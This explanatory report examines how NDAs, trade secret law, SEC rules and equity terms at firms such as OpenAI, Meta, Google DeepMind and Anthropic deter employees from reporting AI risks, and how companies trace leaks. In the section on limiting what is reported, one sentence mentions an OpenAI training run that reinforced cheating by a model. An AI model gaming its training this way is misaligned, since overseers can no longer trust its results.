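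SB 53's threshold depends on the size of the possible incident, not on its size multiplied by its probability. A 2% chance of an incident with 1,000 casualties, or 20 casualties on average, could qualify if a court considered 2% a "material" risk, a term the law does not define. An incident certain to injure 40 people would not qualify.

If the evaluator is a self-employed contractor and the company cancels her contract, she has the same right to sue in New York as an employee. In California, even if the company lied about the test she ran, neither statute helps her unless she can persuade a court that she was really an employee.

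## How do confidentiality agreements and trade secrets limit reporting?

A whistleblower law may stop a company from firing an employee over a report, but she has usually also signed a contract that forbids her to reveal what she knows. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these contracts against whistleblowers. Most employees never find out whether a court would protect them, because the contract deters them from reporting.

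In 2021 Business Insider reviewed 36 agreements that technology workers had shared with it, from large companies such as Facebook, Google and Apple and from small startups. Tech Worker Handbook's *Non-Disclosure Agreements (NDAs)*, a guide for people considering speaking out, reprints the main findings. The NDAs often covered far more than trade secrets, including personnel matters and information the company had not marked as confidential, and some had no end date. All of the separation agreements, which people sign when they leave, contained non-disparagement clauses. Employment lawyers thought many of these clauses could stop a former employee from saying virtually anything about the company.

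More than two-thirds of the workers who shared their agreements with a journalist weren't sure what the agreements stopped them from saying, or whether they were even allowed to show them to a reporter. The sample is small and self-selected, so the figure may not hold for the industry, but workers who kept their agreements private were probably at least as worried.

Companies outside the technology industry also write broad confidentiality agreements. Moberly (2018), in *Confidentiality and Whistleblowing*, gives the example of Jimmy John's, a sandwich chain that for years listed its menus as confidential information. He also explains that nobody knows how common the worst clauses are because companies often make the agreement itself confidential, so researchers rarely see one. It took him more than eight years to get 290 settlements of whistleblower cases from the Labor Department, and 81.7%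 of them had a clause that kept the settlement secret.

### Why an agreement deters even if a court might not enforce it

Vague wording makes people overestimate what their NDAs forbid. In a 2020 poll on Blind, an anonymous message board for employees, nearly 40% of the technology workers who had signed NDAs thought the agreement stopped them from discussing injustices at work. In many states they were wrong. An employee could ask a lawyer, but the lawyer may not be able to give a definite answer, because the outcome depends on how a judge weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the public's interest in the report.

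Employees can also face high legal costs even if they win. Ifeoma Ozoma, who spoke publicly about discrimination at Pinterest, told Insider that people keep quiet because they fear having to hire a lawyer, miss work for depositions and find childcare. As a hypothetical example, suppose an employee thinks there is a 20% chance that the company will sue her. Defending herself would cost $200,000, and she would have a 10% chance of losing and paying another $500,000. Her expected loss is 20% of $250,000, or $50,000. If she were certain to win, it would still be $40,000. A rule that makes the contract unenforceable would therefore remove only a fifth of her expected loss, unless it also made the company less likely to sue or required the company to pay her costs.

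A company has cheaper options than a full lawsuit. It can send a long letter threatening to sue, which the Tech Worker Handbook describes as frightening by design. Even people who never signed anything can receive legal threats. Transformer reported that an AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for public whistleblowing policies. A company can also ask a judge for an injunction, as Tesla did against Lukasz Krupski. A judge may see an injunction as only a short delay, but an employee who ignores it risks being held in contempt of court.

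A non-disparagement clause usually forbids criticism even if it is true, so the company can sue for breach of contract over an accurate statement. In a defamation case, by contrast, the speaker can defend herself by showing that what she said was true.

Many disputes never reach a public court because employment contracts often require arbitration, a private hearing before someone who acts as the judge. Jodi Short, a law professor who has studied NDAs, told Insider that many of them aren't enforceable but that companies enforce them through private means. This secrecy also hurts later employees, who can't look up how earlier cases ended.

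It is hard to say how often any of this happens. Peter Rukin, a lawyer who represents employees, says in the handbook that technology companies typically don't sue over NDAs. Employees may be more afraid than they need to be, or companies may rarely have to sue because fear already keeps employees quiet, or both.

Some people speak out despite an NDA, as Thomas Le Bonniec did. He listened to recordings from Apple's voice assistant, Siri, for a subcontractor called GlobeTech, and heard users' bank account numbers and details of their health and sex lives. His NDA allowed for unspecified "monetary damages" and made no exceptions. "I thought I may end up broke for the rest of my life," he told Willmer and Weinstein (2023), in *‘It’s concerning’: Tech firms are using NDAs to illegally muzzle whistleblowers*. He went public after deciding that the recordings mattered more, and Apple changed Siri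 after an outcry. His case shows that an NDA can make someone hesitate, but it doesn't show how many of his colleagues heard the same recordings and said nothing.

### Meta's arbitration against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams was Facebook's director of global public policy until she left in 2017. Her 2025 memoir, *Careless People*, accuses Mark Zuckerberg and other executives of misconduct. Meta disputes the book and took her to arbitration, where it won a preliminary decision that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company. Political Quarterly's *The Modern Memory Hole* calls the decision an emergency gagging order.

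Meta claims $50,000 for each alleged breach of a former employee's non-disparagement clause, according to The News International's *Former Meta employees sues company, says it is trying to silence her* (2026). Meta also points out that she accepted a $780,000 payout, and says that by accepting it she agreed to settle such disputes by arbitration. Sixteen breaches would cost her $800,000, which is more than the payout.

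In June 2026 she sued Meta in a federal court in California. She argues that the gag order is invalid (Maxwell, 2026, *Meta Whisteblower Files Lawsuit, Accuses Company of ‘Coercive Surveillance’*) and that Meta violated her right to free speech by using an arbitrator to silence her (Law360, *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*). The free-speech argument may be difficult, because the First Amendment normally restrains the government and Meta is a private company. In August she asked the judge to throw out the arbitration decision (Law360, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*). The judge appears not to have ruled by early December.

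She still didn't discuss her own case when she gave the Orwell lecture in London in late November. A year earlier, on stage with the writer Cory Doctorow, she had mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook. A preliminary decision has kept her quiet for more than a year, although no court has ruled on whether her allegations are true. She can't respond to the Meta staff who have denounced the book on social media.

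Meta does have an argument for holding Wynn-Williams to the agreement. She was a senior executive, she took a large sum, and people who settle a dispute usually expect both sides to keep to the terms. That argument is weaker when a company tries to enforce a clause in a junior engineer's hiring paperwork. But the money went to Wynn-Williams, and the people who might have wanted to know about Facebook's treatment of teenagers had no say in the agreement.

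Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026) reports on a lecture in which Wynn-Williams argued that AI insiders need protection from NDAs. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, had announced that week that he would free victims of crime or workplace harassment to speak to anyone they like, even if they have signed an NDA. As described, his plan would not help an engineer worried about a dangerous model.

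### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Google DeepMind's staff have a non-disparagement agreement that continues after they leave, and some have petitioned managers to remove it. In November 2026 Google told *The Washington Post* that it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. The company has begun to leave the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones.

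*Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that dozens of employees had joined a discussion group about the clause. One said that if Google can't enforce it, its purpose must be to intimidate people. That doesn't necessarily follow, since companies often reuse old wording without much thought. But once Google has decided not to enforce the clause, it has little reason to keep it in anyone's contract.

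Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer in London, objected to Google's work for the Israeli government and its contract with the Pentagon. She resigned in October 2026 and criticised the company publicly before it promised not to enforce the clause. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been ready to lose her job but that the risk of a lawsuit from Google was "different". The cost of a lawsuit from a company worth trillions of dollars is usually harder for an employee to estimate than the loss of a job.

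Google's promise helps people like Liguori. It does much less for a current DeepMind employee who wants to warn the public about a model, because it covers only criticism made after leaving. It also doesn't change the separate duty of confidentiality, so a former employee may be able to say that Google is careless about safety but not reveal the test result that convinced her.

### The SEC's rule against impeding reports

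The SEC has the best-developed American rule against restrictive NDAs. Its Rule 21F-17, which followed the Dodd-Frank financial reform law of 2010, forbids anyone to impede direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The rule prohibits enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report.

Companies rarely forbid reports to the government outright, because a court would plainly refuse to enforce such a term. Moberly describes subtler "de facto gag clauses":

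- The employee must tell the company whenever she gives information to an agency, which defeats her right to report to the SEC anonymously.
- She may report but gives up any award, which removes a large incentive.
- She may not disparage the company to regulators. It is hard to report fraud without disparaging someone.
- She owes a fixed sum for any breach. One agreement at the brewer Anheuser-Busch InBev set it at $250,000.

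The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the government contractor KBR, which paid $130,000. By April 2023 it had brought 17 cases, Willmer and Weinstein reported. Brink's, which transports cash, paid $400,000 in 2022. The video game company Activision Blizzard settled in February 2023. Most of its separation agreements explicitly allowed reports to the SEC, but they also required former employees to notify the company before answering requests from government agencies. The SEC concluded that this requirement undermined the rule. None of the three companies admitted wrongdoing.

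Complaints about technology companies became public that spring. In January 2023 the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto had told the SEC that 2022 contracts at Electronic Arts, another video game company, and Block, which runs the payment service Square, banned employees from sharing confidential information with any outsider and made no exception for regulators. Le Bonniec's similar complaint about GlobeTech and Apple, filed in 2020, also became public that spring. Block replied that its code of conduct protects employees who talk to government agencies. Legal experts said the contract itself should contain the exception. That makes sense, because a worried employee will probably read her contract before she looks for a separate policy.

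The law firm represents whistleblowers and so has an interest in finding violations. But Bloomberg News independently checked agreements in recent SEC filings and found at least a dozen companies that had left out the exception. Eight years of enforcement had evidently not fixed the problem. Mary Inman, another whistleblowers' lawyer, called the fines "a small price to pay to silence a whistleblower."

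In July 2024 OpenAI faced a similar complaint. LawAI reports that lawyers for current and former employees told the SEC that the company's agreements violated an SEC rule by failing to exempt reports about securities violations. According to Transformer, the agreements appeared to require staff to seek permission before raising concerns with regulators. If so, they went further than Activision's, which required only notice. OpenAI denied ever trying to bar such disclosures. The complaint led to no known SEC action, but it did lead OpenAI to publish its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, the first leading AI company to do so. OpenAI had already apologised for separate exit agreements that threatened departing employees' vested equity.

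Rule 21F-17 is still in force, but Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, reported in March 2026 that the SEC had de-emphasised cases under it. The SEC's awards to whistleblowers also fell steeply, to $60 million in the 2025 financial year, perhaps partly because it examined claims more strictly. Debevoise still tells its clients to check their confidentiality agreements, severance agreements and training materials against the rule, since a later administration may enforce it more strictly. The prospect of later enforcement may persuade a company's lawyers, but it offers little reassurance to an employee who has to decide this month whether to report.

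Even strict enforcement would probably not help employees who report that their employer has released a dangerous model, unless the company has also misled investors.

California's law is broader. LawAI notes that the state prohibits employers from adopting internal policies that prevent whistleblowing about any kind of lawbreaking. SB 53 also bars frontier developers from using contracts to block the narrower set of reports it protects. Bills in Congress would add an anti-waiver clause for AI whistleblowers generally.

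### Trade secrets and the immunity of 2016

An employee can break state or federal trade secret law even if she never signed an NDA. At an AI developer, test results, training methods and descriptions of safeguards may all qualify as trade secrets.

Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to whistleblowers who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a federal, state or local government official. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law" (quoted by LawAI). The Act also allows whistleblowers to use the secret in a court filing made under seal.

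These conditions exclude disclosures to journalists, who are neither officials nor lawyers, and disclosures to an official at a public meeting, which are not made in confidence. A whistleblower who also takes the files to a new job at a rival is no longer acting solely to report a violation. But the violation need only be "suspected", so she doesn't have to prove that the company broke the law.

The immunity covers liability under trade secret law. If the company instead sues a whistleblower for breaching her NDA, she may still have to persuade a court that enforcing the contract would violate public policy.

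The word "violation" is the biggest obstacle at AI developers. Suppose the company lawfully releases the model that the tester thinks could help someone make a biological weapon, and she sends her results, in confidence, to a state official. She meets every condition except the last, because she isn't reporting a suspected violation.

If she works in New York, section 740 forbids the company to fire her for the report. But that law does not address federal trade secret immunity, and the company might still sue her over the attached test results. A court might well refuse to hold her liable for quietly warning an official about a biological weapon, but she would have to decide whether to report without knowing whether it would.

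SB 53 has narrowed this gap. If the tester suspects that the release breached a large frontier developer's published safety policy, she is now reporting a suspected violation and can rely on the immunity.

*Tailoring a Public Policy Exception to Trade Secret Protection* (Menell, 2017) explains the reasoning behind the immunity, which Congress based on a draft of the article. Menell accepts that companies need NDAs, since a company that let staff talk freely could lose legal protection for its secrets. But these routine agreements can also silence the people best placed to reveal a crime. He therefore proposes letting employees give secrets, under seal, to a trusted intermediary such as a government office, so that the authorities learn about the crime without the secrets reaching competitors.

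Menell also wanted NDAs to tell employees prominently about this right, and Congress partly agreed. Under the Act, an employer that leaves out the notice can still sue the employee, but can't collect extra damages or lawyers' fees from them. The penalty is mild, and a notice about immunity in the middle of a long contract may not reassure many people.

Menell's argument concerns illegal activity, but much of it applies to lawful dangers as well. A sealed report harms the company no more when the danger is lawful, and the public may gain just as much. The main objection to extending the immunity to lawful dangers is that "violation of law" is a fairly objective limit. Without it, an employee could send an official any secret connected with a practice she disliked and call the practice dangerous. A standard such as substantial and specific danger would exclude many of those reports, though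 judges would have to decide what it means for an AI model. Menell also recognises that secrets may leak and that some intermediaries may not deserve trust.

### What the case for secrecy justifies

Tyler Shultz, who helped expose the blood-testing company Theranos, said that "Fraud is not a trade secret." That is a good response to a company that hides fraud, but it is less useful at an AI developer, where an employee's evidence may include real secrets whose release could do harm.

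Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights and training methods. LawAI argues that a law protecting every disclosure would weaken the incentive to do research, because competitors would soon get the results for free. Training methods are harder to protect than weights, which are large files that a company can lock up and monitor. An employee can remember a training method and explain it in a few sentences, and a court cannot undo the disclosure once a rival has learned it.

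Foreign governments and criminals also have reasons to want these secrets. With a stolen copy of the weights, they could use a model without the developer's monitoring and try to train away its refusals. If the tester published her prompts, readers could try them on the model she tested and on other companies' models.

These arguments are about what could happen, and a developer can use them too freely. They are good reasons to stop an employee from publishing weights, training methods or working prompts, but much weaker reasons to stop her from showing the same prompts to a government expert who handles secrets securely. They don't justify a non-disparagement clause at all, since criticism based on public facts reveals no secrets.

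A company can also cite security to hide facts that are merely embarrassing. If it skipped a test, the public benefits from knowing, while a rival learns almost nothing useful. The same is true if its monitoring system was down for three weeks, once the system works again. While the system is still down, an attacker could exploit the news, so a confidential report would be safer than a public one.

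### Reporting no more than the recipient needs

Courts have heard some cases involving whistleblowers who took confidential documents. Charles Erhart, an internal auditor at the banking company BofI Holding, had signed a confidentiality agreement. He found what he believed were securities violations and feared that someone would destroy the evidence, so he emailed documents to his mother. When he sued BofI for retaliation, it countersued for breach of the agreement.

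Moberly writes that in February 2017 a federal court in California allowed Erhart to use whistleblowing as a defence. The court recognised BofI's interest in its secrets and its customers' privacy. But it looked at how closely the documents were connected to the alleged misconduct, and found that he had reasonably chosen only those directly related to it. In 2014 Moberly and two co-authors had recommended much the same test, under which a whistleblower should be able to give the SEC documents relevant to understanding and investigating a possible violation.

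Erhart reported suspected lawbreaking, so his case does not settle what would happen to someone who reported a danger that broke no law. Other courts also need not follow the ruling. But it suggests that an employee who takes ten relevant documents will be in a much better position than one who takes everything she can open. Frances Haugen's 22,000 pages would have been harder to defend under this test.

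The tester worried about biological weapons could decide what to include by asking what each recipient has to do with it.

| Purpose | What she needs to give | What she can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Get legal advice | Dates, her role, what the safety policy requires and what the company did | Prompts, the model's answers, training methods |
| Persuade an agency to investigate | The type of danger, the version of the model, the name and date of the test, who saw the results | Prompts and the dangerous answers |
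| Let the agency's experts repeat the test | The exact prompts and how to score the answers, by a secure route | Weights, training methods, unrelated tests |
| Warn the public | That the model failed a test and the company released it anyway | Anything that would help someone copy the result |

Leaving out details makes a report safer but not necessarily lawful. The federal trade secret immunity does not cover public warnings, however little they reveal, and even the fact that a test failed may be confidential under the tester's NDA. The Tech Worker Handbook says that talking to a lawyer about a private company never breaches an NDA. The federal immunity as written is narrower, since it covers secrets given to a lawyer only in connection with a suspected violation. But the lawyer has to keep the conversation confidential, and the tester can usually get useful advice without revealing any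 prompts.

Classified work is an exception. Tom Devine of the Government Accountability Project warns in the handbook that revealing classified information to a lawyer who lacks the right clearance is especially risky. As AI developers take on more military contracts, more of their staff will have to check what they may disclose before they seek advice.

None of the recipients needs her to hand over the weights. An agency that wants to test the model can ask the company for supervised access. Training methods are harder to leave out of a report if the concern is about the training. For example, OpenAI found that one of its training runs had reinforced cheating, and an employee could hardly have reported that without describing how the run rewarded the model.

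The tester's report is harder to check if she leaves out details. An official who hears only that "a model failed a biology test" can't tell whether the danger is serious, and may reasonably put the report aside. The tester can partly solve this by first identifying the test precisely enough for the agency to ask for the results, then offering the prompts only once the agency has found an expert and a secure way to receive them. If the agency can demand documents, it can get the prompts from the company, and she never has to copy them. If it can't, or if she fears, as Erhart did, that someone will destroy the evidence, she has to choose between keeping copies that the company may sue her over and making a report that nobody can verify.

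## How can company shares be used against someone who speaks?

An employee who criticises her company can lose far more than her salary, even if she reveals no secrets. Some contracts let the company cancel shares she has already earned, or stop her from selling them. Her shares may also lose value because of what she reports, even if nobody retaliates.

### How each lever works

An employee who is dismissed normally loses her unvested equity, whether the company is private or listed on a stock exchange. New staff are most at risk if the company has a "cliff", an initial period in which nothing vests. At most startups, the first 25% of a grant vests after a year, according to *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025). Someone with a $4 million four-year grant who loses her job after 11 months would keep none of it. With monthly vesting and no cliff, she would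 keep about $917,000.

Companies rarely threaten to cancel **vested equity**, because employees regard it as pay they have already received. Cancelling it requires a clause in the employee's contract or in the documents governing the company's shares. This is easier for a private company, which controls those documents and the record of who owns its shares. Once an employee of a listed company has shares in her own brokerage account, the company would normally have to sue to get them back.

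A milder version is a forced sale, in which the holder gets paid but misses any later growth. CNBC (2024) reported that OpenAI's documents once let the company buy back a holder's stake at "fair market value" whenever it chose. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion in May 2024 and $852 billion in March 2026, according to Allocations, an investment-services company, for the later figure. Each share gained proportionally less, because part of the rise came from new investors' money, but a holder forced to sell in 2024 would still have missed a large gain.

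**Exclusion from tender offers** can be used as pressure only while a company is private. The company decides who may sell, how many shares and at what price. An excluded former employee still owns her shares but may have to wait years for a stock market listing before she can sell them.

Some employees hold options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. These often expire about 90 days after the employee leaves. If an employee's vested options let her buy $2 million of shares for $200,000, she has to find the $200,000, and possibly the tax on a $1.8 million gain, before the options lapse. At a listed company, she could sell some of the shares immediately to cover the cost. At a private one, she may have to pay for shares she can't sell. Restricted stock units, another common form of equity, avoid this problem because the employee doesn't have to buy anything.

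The **wish to protect the share price** can keep an employee quiet even if the company makes no threat. In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, joined 11 other former employees in asking to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said he would lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity (Goldman, 2025, *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*).

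Once a company is listed, employees can reduce this risk by selling shares and investing elsewhere. But insider trading law generally forbids someone who knows an important secret about a listed company from selling before the public learns it. An employee who has discovered a serious danger may therefore have to hold her shares until the news is out and the price has fallen.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

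OpenAI used several of these methods at once. Its standard exit papers required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested equity. The agreement barred them for life from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed.

In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one former employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative warned that not signing could affect the employee's equity and added, "we're just doing things by the book." Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

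Another former employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him different papers, which said he would be ineligible for future tender offers unless he signed. He would have kept equity worth millions of dollars but might have been unable to sell it. The documents of the holding company that handled OpenAI's equity also let the company reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its sole discretion.

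Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and safety at OpenAI for two years, resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign. On 11 May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets later estimated it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. By those figures, his family would have had about $300,000 to $350,000 left. He said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company, although he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

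Vox first reported on the exit agreements on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. Vox published internal documents on 22 May. CNBC reported that OpenAI wrote to former employees on 23 May, saying it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the agreements. So Kokotajlo appears to have kept his equity.

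OpenAI also removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It said it was releasing former employees from existing ones, except where the company had also agreed not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes those released as a majority of past employees. AIWI found only five people who had said publicly that OpenAI had released them, and cites an estimate that more than 500 may have signed. Others may have been released without saying so publicly.

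OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity left open who could sell it. The company told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price regardless of where they worked. But CNBC found that in at least two tender offers former employees could sell only $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million. In June 2024 OpenAI gave both groups the same limit and said it would not enforce the forced-sale clause. It also stopped excluding former employees who worked for competitors, an exclusion that seems to conflict with its statement to Vox.

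OpenAI made these changes under public pressure, and no law required them. As Bullock and Arnold point out, its promises did not stop another developer from proposing similar terms.

### What did Sam Altman know?

Altman wrote in his apology, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the clause had been there since 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

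The documents Vox published make this account hard to accept. Altman signed the holding company's incorporation documents, which contained the clauses on cancelling equity and restricting sales, on 10 April 2023. Kwon signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. When Vox asked how the clauses got into the incorporation documents without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not answer directly.

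Altman's signatures show that he approved the terms and had every opportunity to know about them. They don't prove that he had read or remembered every clause, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers prepare, so AIWI goes too far when it treats them as evidence that he was aware of the provisions. In his 2025 court declaration, Markov accused Altman of having "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew. Markov worked for a competitor by then, but his own savings gave him a reason not to damage OpenAI. The company did not comment directly on the accusation.

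### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They warned of risks from AI that ranged from greater inequality to human extinction, and complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They asked AI developers to do four things:

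- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk
- set up anonymous ways to report
- support a culture of open criticism
- not retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. It also pointed to the anonymous hotline it had opened that April. Google did not respond to reporters.

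Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that the letter came with few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in the accompanying *New York Times* article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggests that the signers' agreements may explain why they said so little. That is plausible, but it also means readers could not tell whether the signers were holding back strong evidence or had none.

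All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously. The only current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, whose parent company is publicly traded, and he still works there. OpenAI staff had more reason to worry about their equity, but one named signer is far too few to show that this is why they withheld their names.

### Exit terms, vesting and share sales since 2024

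Anthropic's standard severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, the same month as the SEC complaint about OpenAI's agreements, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing these terms since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the old terms. AIWI's account is inconsistent about whether this promise covered all criticism or only safety concerns. If it covered only safety concerns, it would not protect a former employee who criticised, say, a military contract. AIWI does not report that Anthropic ever threatened anyone's vested equity.

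By January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, was scoring developers on whether they publicly state that such agreements cannot block safety reports. Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta and xAI got 0. A zero means the company had published no such assurance, so its contracts may be better or worse than its score.

Some AI companies have made their vesting rules more favorable to new employees. OpenAI cut its cliff, the time an employee must work before any equity vests, from 12 months to six in April 2025 and ended it that December, and xAI made a similar change in between, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted new employees to take risks without fear of losing their jobs before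 any equity vested. OpenAI was competing for staff and probably had ambitious projects in mind rather than whistleblowing, but the change also helps a new employee who raises a concern. If she is fired, she still loses the equity she would have earned later.

Private share sales still came with conditions. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock from current and former OpenAI staff, but only from people who had received their units more than two years earlier. Such a rule applies to everyone, not just the company's critics, but a recent employee who leaves after a dispute may have no cash from her shares to live on or to pay a lawyer.

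Anthropic's staff no longer depend on such sales. The company listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 18 November 2026, and Anthropic (2026) announced two days later that it had completed the offering at $83 a share. On the first day of trading, current and former employees, along with directors and some others, could sell up to 315 million shares in total. They can sell the rest in stages over about a year, as lock-up agreements, which stop insiders from selling for a time after a listing, expire, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). A former employee who criticises Anthropic can therefore sell unlocked shares without waiting for the company to invite them. Current employees can still lose unvested equity if Anthropic dismisses them.

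Before its listing, Anthropic considered making all employees sell shares through plans that fix the dates and amounts in advance, according to a report by Dong Jing (2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Listed companies usually reserve such plans for executives and let other staff trade freely for a few weeks after each set of results. A fixed plan reduces flexibility, but it could help a whistleblower because sales she scheduled before discovering a problem could go ahead without looking like insider trading.

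### An illustration: a $4 million grant

Suppose an AI developer dismisses an employee because she reported a danger. She has a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years, half of it already vested, and a salary of $300,000. She is out of work for a year, then wins double back pay, a remedy in one of the pending federal bills. (The case is hypothetical and leaves out taxes and legal costs.)

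If back pay means salary alone, she receives $600,000. Half of that replaces her lost salary, leaving $300,000 to offset losses on her shares. The table covers each lever separately.

| Lever | Loss on her shares | Loss after the remaining $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She loses her unvested equity | $2 million | $1.7 million |
| The company cancels her vested equity | $2 million | $1.7 million |
| The company excludes her from tender offers | None at first, but she can't sell $2 million of shares | Depends on the price when she can sell |
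| Her vested equity is options, which would cost $200,000 to exercise, and they lapse | $1.8 million | $1.5 million |
| Her report lowers the share price by 20% | $400,000 on her vested shares | $100,000 |

Dismissal costs her the $2 million in unvested equity, and any other losses add to that. If the company also cancels her vested equity, she loses $4 million, and the remaining $300,000 covers less than a tenth of it. The $2 million figure is too high if she would have left soon anyway, or if a new employer gives her a similar grant.

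Exclusion from tender offers could leave her richer or poorer. If the shares halve in value before she can sell, she loses $1 million, and if they double, she gains $2 million. But she can't choose when to sell, and she may need the money while she is unemployed.

She would recover much more if back pay included equity. During her year out of work, $1 million of equity would have vested, so her back pay would be $1.3 million, or $2.6 million when doubled. That is more than the $2.3 million she lost in salary and unvested equity. Even without doubling, $1.3 million is over twice the $600,000 she would get from double her salary, so the definition of back pay matters more than the doubling for someone with this much equity.

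Neither version compensates her for a fall in the share price. A law against retaliation doesn't cover the fall because her employer didn't impose it as a penalty.

### Can wealthy employees better afford to speak?

One could argue that staff at AI developers need less protection than other workers because they are so rich. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity between them when it listed (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That is an average of about $44 million each, though a few very large holdings may account for much of the total. Someone with even a tenth of the average could pay a lawyer and live without a salary for years.

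This argument holds for money an employee can spend. If the employee in the illustration had already sold her $2 million of vested shares, she could live on $150,000 a year for 13 years. But if she worked for a private company that controlled her only chance to sell, she might be a millionaire on paper and still struggle to pay a lawyer. Kokotajlo was in roughly that position. An employee has more to lose by speaking when more of her wealth is in her employer's shares.

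Employees don't always sell shares to spread their risk when they can. Anthropic's tender offer in April 2026, at a valuation of $350 billion, attracted fewer sellers than it had room for because staff preferred to keep their shares, according to Augment's *OpenAI's $6.6B Tender*. Keeping them proved profitable, since the listing price seven months later valued the company at about $1.1 trillion. But it also left staff with more to lose if they or a colleague reported something that alarmed investors. The shares have already shown that they can fall quickly, closing their third day of trading at $88.30, 21% below the opening price of $111.50.

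Kokotajlo and Markov both spoke despite the risk to their savings, so a large financial stake doesn't stop everyone from speaking. To find out how much it deters people, researchers would have to compare employees with similar concerns but different amounts of spare money.

As Anthropic's lock-ups end, more of its staff will be able to afford to speak, but also to quit. Palazzolo raises the possibility of departures in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* An employee who no longer needs her salary may find it easier to leave quietly than to spend years in a dispute with her employer, and after leaving she will no longer see new test results.

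## How do companies identify and punish people who speak, and why is retaliation hard to prove?

An AI developer can punish an employee for speaking out by dismissing her, which can cost her millions of dollars in shares, but it first has to identify her. Technology companies are good at this because almost everything their staff do at work leaves a record. It is harder for the employee to prove why the company dismissed her, because the company holds those records and she usually loses access to them the day she leaves.

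### How companies trace a disclosure

If someone leaks a document to the press, an investigator can start with the access logs. Storage systems record who opened, copied or printed a file, so the company can list everyone who had it before the story appeared. The investigator can then search email and chat for people who discussed the subject, and check work laptops for files that someone copied or sent elsewhere.

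Even if the source passed on only facts, the company can work out who knew them. Suppose an article contains three facts from inside a company of 5,000 people, and 200 people knew each one. If knowing one fact didn't make someone more likely to know the others, about eight people would have known any given two, and probably only the source would have known all three. Colleagues on the same project know many of the same things, so the actual list would be longer, but it could still be short enough for the company to interview everyone on it.

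Companies can also mark documents in advance. Elon Musk wrote in 2022 that Tesla had once caught a leaker by sending staff what looked like identical emails, each with its own pattern of one or two spaces between sentences. An email with ten such gaps can have 1,024 versions.

AI has made it easier to search for the source of a leak. AIWI lists a February 2026 report that OpenAI's security team had built a custom version of ChatGPT with access to internal documents, emails and Slack messages. The team reportedly used it to compare news articles based on leaks with those records and find out which employees had the information. Doing this by hand would take so long that a company might bother only after a serious leak, but with such a tool it can check every article.

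A match of this kind shows only that someone could have been the source. That person may have told a colleague, or the reporter may have had two sources who each knew half the story. AI models also make mistakes when they read large collections of messages, as METR's AI readers did.

An employee who has already complained inside the company is an obvious suspect if the same concern later appears in a newspaper. California's section 1102.5 protects people whose employer believes they have reported a violation or might report one, even if the employer is wrong. But it probably doesn't help her if the employer wrongly thinks she went to a journalist, because it doesn't protect reports to the press.

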